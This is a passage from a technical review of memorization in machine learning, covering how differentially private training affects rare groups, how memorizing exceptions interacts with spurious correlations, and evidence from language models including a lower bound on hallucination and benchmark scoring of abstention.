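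Zhang and colleagues measure memorization by how closely the network's weights align with the noise in a training example. This alignment builds up during training, but clipping limits how much each step contributes, and the noise added for privacy disrupts the alignment. Their upper bound on test error also has a larger privacy term for tail inputs, which includes a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, that is absent from the term for ordinary inputs. They conclude that privacy hurts tail inputs more, but as in the 2025 study, a weaker upper bound does not prove a larger error. Their definition of tail inputs also selects those to which the non-private network responds strongly, so a different network would probably respond less even if privacy did no harm.

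Zhang and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. On synthetic data with five equally large classes and ε = 8, private training almost eliminated the alignment with noise. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the class features were strong but fell sharply when they were weak. They also ranked test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by how much each added to the variation within its class. The ordinary networks were about equally accurate on the most and least unusual images, while the private networks did much worse on the most unusual.

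Class size cannot explain this result, since the classes in both datasets are about equally large. It is less clear whether lost label memorization explains it. The ranking depends on pixels, so it may pick out images with odd brightness or thick strokes whose labels are easy to predict. Feldman and Zhang found that few MNIST digits had high memorization scores, which suggests that the accuracy loss on unusual digits comes mainly from weaker general features.

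In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026), each class has a common feature and a rare one, and the bound on test loss separates three causes of unequal losses. For a group that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the data and has a feature of length $\|u\|$, the bound has the form

$$\underbrace{e^{-c\,\Lambda\gamma\|u\|^2 T/m}\,L_0}_{\text{not yet learned}} + \underbrace{O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\gamma\Lambda}\right)}_{\text{limited data}} + \underbrace{O\!\left(\frac{m\,\sigma}{\Lambda\gamma\|u\|}\right)}_{\text{privacy noise}}.$$

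Here $L_0$ is the loss before training, $m$ is the number of neurons per class, $\sigma$ is the privacy noise and $c$ is a constant. The factor $\Lambda$ is the cap divided by the typical size of the group's inputs, so it is small when clipping is severe. The model can do badly on a group because the group is rare, its distinguishing feature is weak or clipping removes most of its gradients.

The first term shrinks more slowly for a rare group. When it has fallen to $e^{-12}$ of its starting value for a common group, or 0.0006%, it is still at $e^{-1}$, or 37%, for an otherwise identical group that is one-twelfth as common. Longer training would reduce the first term further, but under a fixed ε the noise must grow with $\sqrt{T}$, which raises the last term. Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss that rises as a group becomes rarer or its feature weaker, so with enough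 data and training, a rare group does have a higher loss in this model.

Xu and Chen's experiments don't separate the causes as clearly. In the synthetic data, the four groups had features of length 4, 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and made up 44%, 22%, 22% and 11% of the data, so the rarest group also had the weakest feature. Only the two middle groups differed in feature strength but not in size. To weaken features in real images, Xu and Chen added borders and shrank the pictures to fit. With 75% padding, accuracy under differentially private training fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. But shrinking a picture also removes detail, which would lower the accuracy of a network trained without privacy too.

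*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for linear models. The noise disturbs all the weights equally, but the signal that distinguishes a small group is weak, so the noise can overwhelm it. In its experiments, private training preserved accuracy for majority groups but sharply reduced it for underrepresented ones, in some cases nearly to zero.

### When the larger group loses more

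The smaller group does not always lose the most accuracy. Xu and colleagues also trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with ε between 2.7 and 4.0 to predict income in two census datasets. The table shows accuracy without differential privacy and the percentage points lost with it.

| Data | Men | Accuracy | Loss | Women | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 76.1% | 7.4 | 14,695 | 91.2% | 2.8 |
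| Adult, equal groups | 14,000 | 74.8% | 5.4 | 14,000 | 89.9% | 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 80.1% | 15.3 | 30,147 | 77.4% | 4.7 |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 83.4% | 8.6 | 10,000 | 70.6% | 24.0 |

In the first three rows, men lose more accuracy than women, although they are never the smaller group. Xu and colleagues conclude that private training doesn't consistently penalize the underrepresented group or the one with lower accuracy, and that gradient size is a better guide to which group loses more. However, the last row shows that after they removed two-thirds of the women from the Dutch data, women's loss rose from 4.7 points to 24.0 and men's fell. Underrepresentation therefore has a large effect in these data, but other differences between the groups can outweigh it.

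On the Adult dataset, the private model probably lost more accuracy on men than on women because it predicted a low income for nearly everyone, and a larger share of men have high incomes. About 75% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, including roughly 69% of the men and 89% of the women. The model's accuracy was close to these shares, at 75.1% overall, 68.7% for men and 88.4% for women.

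These results reveal little about memorization, because a logistic regression with about 40 inputs can hardly memorize individual labels among tens of thousands of people. Neither the census data nor the 24-point loss for women is therefore evidence for or against Feldman's theory. The results do show that DP-SGD can produce large disparities even in a model that memorizes little.

### Pretrained networks and chest X-rays

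Berrada and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that private training does not have to widen disparities. They used DP-SGD to fine-tune a network of 72 million weights, pretrained on 14 million public photographs, to detect up to 14 medical findings in chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with a finding higher than a random one without it.

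| Dataset | X-rays | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,000 | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |

Berrada and colleagues then divided the MIMIC-CXR patients by age, sex and race, including combinations of the three, and compared each subgroup's AUC with that of the whole population. Averaged over 20 training runs, the private and ordinary networks had similar disparities, and neither was systematically worse. The results varied more for smaller subgroups, but the average difference stayed close to zero. They found the same pattern for CheXpert and for stricter privacy.

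This is good evidence about demographic groups in large datasets, but AUC can miss some kinds of harm. If private training lowers everyone's scores equally, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more patients with a disease fall below the threshold for a positive result. A group with more disease would then lose more accuracy. Demelius and colleagues found that DP-SGD increased the difference in accuracy between men and women on the Adult data, but not the difference in AUC.

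The subgroups are also much larger than the rare cases in Feldman's theory. A subgroup with 1% of the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR would have about 3,800. The theory predicts losses on rare presentations within such a subgroup, such as an unusual implant that appears once or twice, and these losses could be too few to show in the subgroup's average. Losses on very small subgroups would be hard to measure. With 50 X-rays that show a finding and 500 that don't, an AUC near 80% has a standard error of almost 4 points, more than twice the overall loss at ε = 8. Comparing two networks on the same X-rays removes only part of this error. Berrada and colleagues warn that disparities may be similar only when subgroups are above a minimum size, and they recommend checking each application.

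The results also do not establish that pretraining removes the need to memorize. It plausibly could, since better features make more of the rare labels predictable, but the guarantee at ε = 8 still allows a lot of memorization. For a finding that is equally likely to be present or absent, the guarantee only requires the error rate on singletons to be at least 0.03%.

At ε = 1, the required error is 27%, so the stricter setting is a better test. The overall loss could still be small. If singletons came from 8% of future data, as in Feldman's Zipf example with 50,000 subpopulations, an error of 27% on them would lower accuracy by about 2 points. The measured losses of 3.6 and 4.7 points of AUC are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with a long tail of X-rays whose labels a network has to memorize. A direct test would compare private and ordinary networks on rare X-rays whose labels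 the ordinary network had memorized.

Careful training may matter at least as much as pretraining for keeping the disparities small. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also used pretrained networks for faces and animals, yet their private networks did worse on small groups. Berrada and colleagues had more data and used much larger batches, a network designed to work without batch normalization (a common component that is incompatible with DP-SGD), and weights averaged over training. They also found no extra disparities in private networks they trained from scratch on smaller datasets.

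How much pretraining helps depends on the new data. Xu and Chen pretrained networks on upright images, then privately fine-tuned and tested them on rotated ones. A rotation of 67.5 degrees lowered accuracy from 99% to 94% on MNIST, and from 91% to 37% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Rotation could also hurt ordinary fine-tuning, so privacy may not explain the whole drop. And X-rays look very different from the photographs in Berrada and colleagues' pretraining data, so a change of subject need not ruin the method. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not what a network memorizes during pretraining.

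### Remedies and their costs

Since a single cap affects groups differently, Xu and colleagues proposed a separate one for each group. Their method, DPSGD-F, sets the cap for group $k$ to

$$C_k = C_0\left(1 + \frac{\text{share of group } k\text{'s gradients longer than } C_0}{\text{share of all gradients longer than } C_0}\right).$$

If 60% of a group's gradients exceed a base cap of 1, compared with 20% overall, the method sets that group's cap to 4. It adds noise to the counts used to calculate these percentages, which takes only a small part of the privacy budget. It then scales the gradient noise to the largest cap, so every group gets at least the stated guarantee and groups with lower caps get stronger protection.

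On MNIST with 500 8s, DPSGD-F reduced the accuracy loss on 8s from 68.1 points to 4.3 and the loss on 2s from 7.1 to 2.8. The highest cap was close to 3, and 8s lost 20.1 points under a uniform cap of 3, so most of the further reduction to 4.3 came from treating the groups differently. The common digits did slightly worse than under a uniform cap of 5, where 2s lost only 1.5 points. In the Dutch data with fewer women, losses fell to 2.8 points for men and 4.4 for women. Because ε was essentially unchanged, these results also confirm that this level of privacy did not require the original losses.

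Equal accuracy losses are not a sufficient goal, though. Xu and colleagues also tried weighting each group's gradients in inverse proportion to its size. On MNIST, accuracy then fell by 15.1 points on both 8s and 2s. This is fair in a narrow sense, but it doubled the loss on 2s and raised the overall loss from 10.8 points to 15.0.

DPSGD-F may also be hard to use on other datasets. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, could not get good overall accuracy with it on CelebA, iNaturalist or UTKFace, another face dataset. They instead sampled small groups more often, making each example's sampling probability inversely proportional to the size of its group. On CelebA, with ε between 2 and 12, this reduced the largest accuracy gap between groups by 40 to 60 points, while average accuracy fell by about 8 points.

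Sampling an example more often weakens privacy, because each appearance in a batch can leak information. The overall guarantee depends on the highest sampling rate. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training faces, so when the data is divided into four groups, the method draws each of their images about 29 times as often as uniform sampling would. Keeping the same ε then requires much more noise, fewer steps or smaller batches. On iNaturalist, where the smallest group was very small, the method reduced the gap but also greatly lowered overall accuracy.

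Both methods require group labels during training, but another variant of DP-SGD, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, does not. It shrinks all gradients by a common factor, which preserves their relative sizes, but Demelius and colleagues found that its benefits may not hold across different settings. The group-specific caps in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, which even out the risk of leaks, left accuracy nearly unchanged on two tabular datasets. On MNIST and UTKFace, they lowered accuracy by about 2%, in addition to a similar loss from ordinary DP-SGD.

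Kulynych and colleagues' experiments also bear on whether memorization helps rare groups. Ordinary networks fitted most of the training faces in CelebA's worst-performing group, blond men, so sampling those faces more often barely changed test accuracy. Under DP-SGD, training and test accuracy stayed close, and sampling the group more often raised both. Kulynych and colleagues prove that privacy limits the gap between training and test accuracy, but at ε = 8 their limit is 99.9 points, so the small gap must come from the training method. With extra sampling, private networks reached 86.0% on the worst group, compared with 82.4% for ordinary networks with extra sampling and weight decay. On iNaturalist, ordinary networks did better in the same comparison, 70.6% to 51.4%.

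## Datasets where memorization harms the rare subgroup

Ordinary networks can fit most of CelebA's training pictures of blond men and still misclassify about half of new ones. Some researchers argue that fitting these rare examples contributes to the errors. Their explanation starts with a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in most training data but not in a minority subgroup. In CelebA, nearly all blond people are women, so a network can use signs of a person's sex to predict hair color.

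The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is usually a good clue. The table gives the number of training pictures in each group. (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the same sizes with the two kinds of bird swapped.)

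| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network can classify 95% of these pictures correctly from the background and memorize the other 240. It then makes no training errors, but it will classify a new duck in a forest as a landbird unless the picture resembles one it has memorized. Average accuracy can hide such failures, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

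### Why a larger model can do worse

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues examined the role of model size. On CelebA they progressively widened a ten-layer network. On Waterbirds they trained linear classifiers on up to 10,000 random combinations of a pretrained network's features. They gave examples from small groups more weight in the loss to compensate for the imbalance. As the models grew well beyond the size needed for zero training error, average test error fell but worst-group error rose.

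Their explanation, which they prove for a linear model, is that large models favor solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training pictures have the usual background and 50 are exceptions. The background gives the right label for all of the 950 and none of the 50. The bird's shape gives the right label for 90% of each group, because some birds are blurred or partly hidden. A network that relies on the background has to memorize 50 pictures, while one that relies on shape has to memorize 100. A preference for memorizing less therefore leads the network to rely on the background.

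A small model that can't memorize anything has to rely on one of the two rules. If the two groups have equal weight in the loss, the background rule has an error of 50% and the shape rule 10%, so the model learns shape. A large model can reach zero training error with either rule by memorizing the exceptions, whatever the weights are, so the weighting no longer favors shape. Discarding majority pictures works better because, with 50 pictures from each group, the background rule requires memorizing 50 pictures and the shape rule only 10. Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding majority examples gave large models a low minority error where weighting had failed.

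The example also meets the two conditions identified in simulations. The majority must be large enough, and the spurious feature must be a cleaner signal than the feature that determines the label. If the exceptions made up more than 10% of the pictures, or if shape were right more than 95% of the time, relying on shape would require less memorization.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group DRO, which minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Group DRO has little effect on a network that fits every training example, because every group's loss is then near zero. Combining group DRO with unusually strong weight decay or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Strong regularization without group DRO did not help.

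In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) dispute that model size itself is harmful. They trained image and language models of many sizes without weighting the groups, and larger models did no worse on the worst-performing group. For pretrained networks on Waterbirds, increasing depth from 18 to 152 layers cut that group's error by about 18%.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the example, a small model trained without weighting also relies on the background, because predicting from background gives 5% error and predicting from shape gives 10%. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found high worst-group error at every model size without weighting. The ability to memorize therefore prevents weighting from correcting the shortcut, but models learn the shortcut even without that ability. Pretraining may help larger models by making shape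 a cleaner signal.

### Memorization as a substitute for a rule

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, argue that memorizing exceptions removes the incentive to learn what the exceptions have in common with everything else. They show this with a simplified input

$$x = (x_y,\; \gamma x_a,\; \epsilon),$$

where the core feature $x_y$ depends only on the true label $y$, the spurious feature $x_a$ depends only on an attribute $a$ such as the background, and $\epsilon$ is random detail unique to each example. The factor $\gamma$, set to 5 in their illustration, makes the spurious feature easier to learn. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the training data and half of the test data.

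Without the random detail, the model first relies on the background, but the exceptions keep the loss high until it switches to the core feature, after which it does well on every group. With the random detail, the model can fit the exceptions individually and never switches. For a linear model with very little regularization and a large training set, Bayat and colleagues prove that training accuracy is perfect in both cases, but predictions on new inputs approach $y$ without the random detail and $a$ with it, so the model trained with it gets every new exception wrong.

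This sequence depends on the network learning the background first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, observed this in a network trained on Waterbirds. They also prove that a simplified model learns the spurious feature first when $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the majority's share of the data. In Waterbirds that share is 95%, so the background has to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the bird.

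Bayat and colleagues propose a remedy, memorization-aware training (MAT), which removes the advantage of using the background. Two networks each train on half of the data and predict the labels of the other half, so every picture gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. After a calibration step, the logarithms of these held-out probabilities are added to the main network's scores during training.

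For example, suppose the held-out prediction for a duck in a forest is 95% landbird. During training, the wrong label starts with a lead of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 that the network has to overcome. A duck on a lake starts with a similar lead for the right label, so learning to associate water with waterbirds reduces the loss very little. The added scores are not used when the network classifies new pictures.

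The table compares this method with ordinary training. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the misleading clue. In CivilComments, it must decide whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of demographic groups are the misleading clue.

| Dataset | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | MAT, average | MAT, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
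| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% | 69.5% | 84.3% | 74.0% |

These results are for models selected using group labels. Without any group labels, the gains on the first three datasets were still substantial, but worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 68.1%, compared with 67.2% for ordinary training.

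Bayat and colleagues also estimated each Waterbirds picture's memorization score. Under ordinary training, the exceptions had higher scores than the usual pictures. Under MAT, scores were lower overall and similar across groups. These results fit their explanation but don't show that less memorization caused the improvement. MAT also emphasizes exceptions more in training, and two other methods that do this reached about 90% accuracy on Waterbirds' worst group. A network that has learned to use shape would have low memorization scores in any case, because it could predict the exceptions without training on them.

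### Networks often learn the rule anyway

Networks have some reason to learn the core feature on Waterbirds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson fine-tuned pretrained networks on versions of the dataset with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested them on normal pictures and on birds against plain gray.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, normal pictures | Worst group, gray background |
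|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks recognized birds about equally well in all three cases once the background was removed. They had the relevant features but gave the background too much weight. The training set in the last row contained no exceptions to memorize, yet the network misclassified most exceptions in testing. Whatever the network did with the exceptions, including 5% of them in training raised worst-group accuracy by 35 points.

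This suggests a remedy that needs little compute, which is to keep the features and retrain only the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. It works much better with new pictures than with the original training pictures, probably because the features already reflect the labels the network memorized. But Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement when the new data had the same group imbalance as the training data, and large gains when the groups were better balanced.

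Networks don't always learn the features they need. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or truck. They could recover the vehicle from the network's features almost as well as from a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of images, but not when it matched in every image. *Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a more general condition for learning the core feature, which is that it must be much less noisy than the spurious one. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that retrained models could still rely on spurious features.

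### Which neurons store the exceptions

If a network stores exceptions separately from its general rule, removing the neurons that store them should affect those exceptions in the training pictures and little else. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this by switching off the channels (groups of neurons) with the largest weights in a network trained on Waterbirds. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of their settings.

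| Group | One channel off: training | One channel off: test | Three off: training | Three off: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 4.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 3.6 | 1.3 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The largest effect was on waterbirds on land, where accuracy changed by 10.7 points in training and only 0.3 in testing, as one would expect from neurons that memorize. But the training set has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so 10.7 points is six pictures. For landbirds on water, switching off three channels changed test accuracy more than training accuracy.

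The network also had not memorized most of what it got wrong. Before any changes, it fitted only 48% of the training landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land, and its test accuracy on these groups was 36% and 57%. Their average memorization score can therefore be only about 0.12. The network made errors on new exceptions at a rate not much higher than in training, so it is a poor example of a network that fits all its training data and then fails on new examples.

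Fine-tuning the network to give similar features with and without its largest channels raised worst-group accuracy from 64.0% to 80.9%. The gain is weaker evidence about memorization than it seems, because the fine-tuning also changed the loss function. With the usual loss, accuracy reached 71.3%.

*FairDropout* (2025) tested the faces of 100 blond men and 100 people from other groups in CelebA. For each face, it removed the most important neurons one after another until the network's prediction changed. Predictions for the blond men changed after fewer removals, and removing a blond man's neurons reduced training accuracy on the worst group less than removing those of someone from another group. This suggests that the network stores each blond man's face separately. The first result could also be because the network's predictions for the blond men were less confident to begin with.

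### How this fits with the long tail

The example with 1,000 pictures can also show when memorization helps. Suppose 80% of new exceptions resemble one in the training data, and a network that has memorized the training exceptions gets 90% of the similar ones right. Feldman's theory requires this coupling for photographs. The network then gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all new exceptions right. If new pictures have the same mix as the training data, accuracy is as follows:

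| What the network relies on | Usual pictures | Exceptions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Background and memorized exceptions | 100% | 72% | 98.6% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If shape carried no information, every entry in the last row would be 50%, and memorization would be the best option for the exceptions. This is Feldman's case, where no rule that the network could learn covers the rare examples. When shape is informative, memorization leaves accuracy on the exceptions 18 points below what the network could reach by using shape. If memorizing a picture doesn't help with similar ones, as in the theorem by Bayat and colleagues, accuracy on the exceptions is 0% instead of 72%, and the loss is 90 points.

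Even when shape works, the second row has the highest overall accuracy. Feldman's theorem concerns overall accuracy on data like the training data, so a low worst-group accuracy does not contradict it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss as long as new data come from the same distribution. This trade-off may also be why MAT lowered average accuracy on three of the four datasets.

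Limiting memorization can hurt or help the exceptions, depending on what the network learns instead. Under the ordinary objective, a network that can't memorize relies on the background, and the exceptions lose 72 points. If the objective gives the groups equal weight, the network uses shape instead, and the exceptions gain 18 points. This explains why strong regularization helped the worst group only when combined with a group objective. Pruning or private training with the ordinary objective would therefore probably hurt the exceptions, even in a dataset where memorization had kept the network from learning a better rule.

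### Wrong labels in common subpopulations

Memorization can also reduce accuracy without a shortcut, when a mislabeled picture has many correctly labeled neighbors. Suppose annotators independently label 10% of herons as storks, and a nearest-neighbor rule fits every label. A new heron gets the label of the most similar training picture, so the rule is right 90% of the time however many herons are in the training set.

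With a single training heron, a model can do no better than fit its label. With three similar ones, a majority vote of their labels is right 97.2% of the time, so fitting every label lowers accuracy by 7.2 points. With 25, the vote is almost always right and the loss is 10 points. If annotators mislabeled 10% of the pictures in one subgroup and 2% elsewhere, that subgroup would lose about five times as much accuracy in its common subpopulations as other subgroups would in theirs. Limiting memorization would then help that subgroup most, if it had few rare cases of its own. Wrong labels on ordinary pictures may also explain why the penalty on identifying individual images helped on mislabeled ImageNet.

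The harm depends on how much each wrong label affects predictions on other inputs. In a regression experiment, Bayat and colleagues added noise to the training targets and varied the amount of irrelevant detail in the inputs. With a little detail, the model attached the noise to individual training points and stayed accurate between them. With none, it had to distort its whole curve to fit the noise and did badly. With too much, it relied on the detail instead of the real pattern. Bayat and colleagues call the first outcome "good" memorization, though it is harmless rather than helpful. Memorizing a valid example is useful when it changes predictions on similar inputs, and memorizing a mislabeled one is harmful for the same reason.

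### Telling the cases apart

A unique heron, a duck in a forest and an ordinary heron labeled "stork" can all have high memorization scores, so a high score can't distinguish between them. Scores based on training loss have the same limitation. Fazla and Hashemi show that on Waterbirds such scores mostly reflect the background, so a common bird in an unusual place can look harder than an unusual bird in a common place. They scored bird and background separately to select 10% of the training pictures (about 480), and training on these alone raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points.

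A practitioner would need at least three further measurements. The table gives the results one would expect in clear cases.

| Measurement | Rare case with no rule | Exception to a shortcut | Wrong label among many right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on similar new examples | Positive | Small | Negative |
| Accuracy on the rare group after retraining the last layer on new, balanced data | Little change | Large gain | Little change |
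| Second opinion on the label | Confirms it | Confirms it | Rejects it |

The second test is the least compute-intensive way to find a rule that the network has learned but underuses. A large gain is good evidence of such a rule, but no gain is inconclusive because the network may never have learned the feature. In that case, it would be worth retraining the whole network with limited memorization and equal weight for each group. If accuracy on new members of the rare group then rises, the network was probably memorizing labels that it could have predicted with a rule. Comparing training and test accuracy within the group also helps because low accuracy on both means that the network did not memorize most of the group.

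Most of these checks require knowing which groups matter. In medicine, that may become clear only after a model is in use, as Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. They prove that any population with at least two groups has a group for which, if group DRO omits it, either ordinary training is just as good for the remaining groups or group DRO allows a solution that makes the omitted group worse off. A developer who limits memorization and corrects a shortcut for the known groups could therefore still reduce accuracy on a rare group that nobody has labeled.

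## Evidence from language models and image generators

Nobody can work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a language model's training text gives the date only once, perhaps in an obituary, that sentence is like a singleton, and the model must either memorize the date or guess. Researchers have proved the link with label memorization for arbitrary facts of this kind and have measured it in small language and translation models. The evidence is only suggestive for reasoning on unusual inputs and for the effects of compression.

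### Counterfactual memorization

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its training documents have no separate labels. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore adapted Feldman's score to whole documents. The counterfactual memorization of a document $x$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(A(S),x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\left[M(A(S),x)\right],$$

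where $S$ is a random subset of the training documents and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text.

Researchers trained 400 language models, each with about 112 million weights, on each of three collections: news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. Each model saw a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. In all three collections, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points higher on training documents than on new ones, which is roughly the average memorization score. Text in capital letters, tables and documents in several languages had the highest scores, followed by reports of specific events. Some of the hardest documents had low scores because the models could not learn them even when trained on them.

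A model is more likely to recall a training passage verbatim if the passage occurs often, but counterfactual memorization becomes less likely because removing one copy leaves the others in the training data. Among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between the counterfactual memorization score and the number of duplicates was −0.39. A model could therefore recite a famous speech even if every copy of it has a score near zero.

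Zhang and colleagues also measured influence on new documents. The pairs with the highest influence were nearly identical texts. In one pair, with an influence of 0.38, only the web address differed. Two differently worded reports of the same turkey recall had an influence of 0.04. As with the near-duplicates in CIFAR-100, this is weak evidence that memorizing rare text helps with new text that is merely similar. The models trained for 60 passes through the data, but accuracy on new text began to fall after about five, so some of the memorization probably hurt accuracy.

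### Text classification and translation

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) tested the long-tail theory on three text classification tasks. In one, DistilBERT classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The negative sentences it memorized most contained a larger share of positive phrases (36%) than negative sentences overall (23%). Removing the 30% of training sentences with the highest memorization scores lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70.

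The direction of the difference fits the theory, but the difference is only about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences. Zheng and Jiang also estimated the scores from a single trained model, using influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Usynin and colleagues warn that in deep networks these approximations correlate poorly with the effects of actually removing examples.

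For translation, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) did retrain, in *Memorisation Cartography*. They used a million sentence pairs for each of five language pairs and trained 40 models on random halves of the data. Sentences with rare words tended to have higher memorization scores (a correlation of −0.46 with the frequency of the rarest word in the translation). Examples with high scores also mattered most for the models' performance, with some exceptions for hallucination (a translation unrelated to the original). *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) had already connected hallucination to the long-tail theory. Dankers and colleagues report that, in its experiments, hallucinations were more common among highly memorized examples. A translation memorized for one exact sentence may not help much when the sentence changes slightly.

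### Facts stated once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on how often a model states falsehoods about arbitrary facts. They assumed that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of equally likely ones and independently of the answers to other questions. They also assumed that the training data contain no mistakes, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. The bound does not count "I don't know" as an error.

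The proof turns the language model into a classifier that accepts an answer as true if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, the threshold is 1/364. The classifier is tested on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. If a person never appears in the training data, the model's probabilities cannot depend on the true date, so the classifier is wrong half the time on average. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. If the model answers, it is therefore wrong about nearly everyone missing from its training data.

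The last step estimates how many questions concern such people. By a method due to Alan Turing, this share is close to the singleton rate $s$, the share of training statements whose question appears only once. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and their probability in the data.

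Suppose 20% of birthday statements are singletons and the model is calibrated, so $\delta = 0$. The table shows the lower bound, along with the error that Kalai and colleagues prove a simple algorithm can achieve by memorizing every stated date and guessing the rest.

| Training statements | Error is at least | Achievable error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no information | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
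| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The 20% refers to statements, not people. If 20 million people each appear once and a million famous people each appear 80 times, the singletons make up 95% of the people but only 20% of the statements.

This bound corresponds to the lowest possible error in Feldman's theory, not to the accuracy lost by limiting memorization, because the simple algorithm gets every singleton right and is wrong only about people who never appeared. Any failure to memorize adds to this error. Suppose each of the 50,000 points in the earlier Zipf example, where 17% of the samples are singletons, is a person with 365 possible birthdays. The best model is then wrong on about 17% of questions, and a model that also guesses the birthdays it saw only once is wrong on another 8%.

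Many facts are easier to guess than birthdays. A person's name often gives a clue to their nationality, for example, and the bound doesn't apply to facts with such clues. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of the result that doesn't cover questions or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound gives no information once the training corpus is too large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it.

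### Abstaining and looking facts up

A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the system is badly calibrated, with a large $\delta$. Standard pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero, since a model that gave these answers too much or too little total probability could lower its loss by rescaling their probabilities. Later training can raise $\delta$ again.

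Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only raise the score. They propose giving one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, with $t$ stated in the question. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds $t$. At $t$ = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), and a random guess at a birthday would lose almost 3 points on average.

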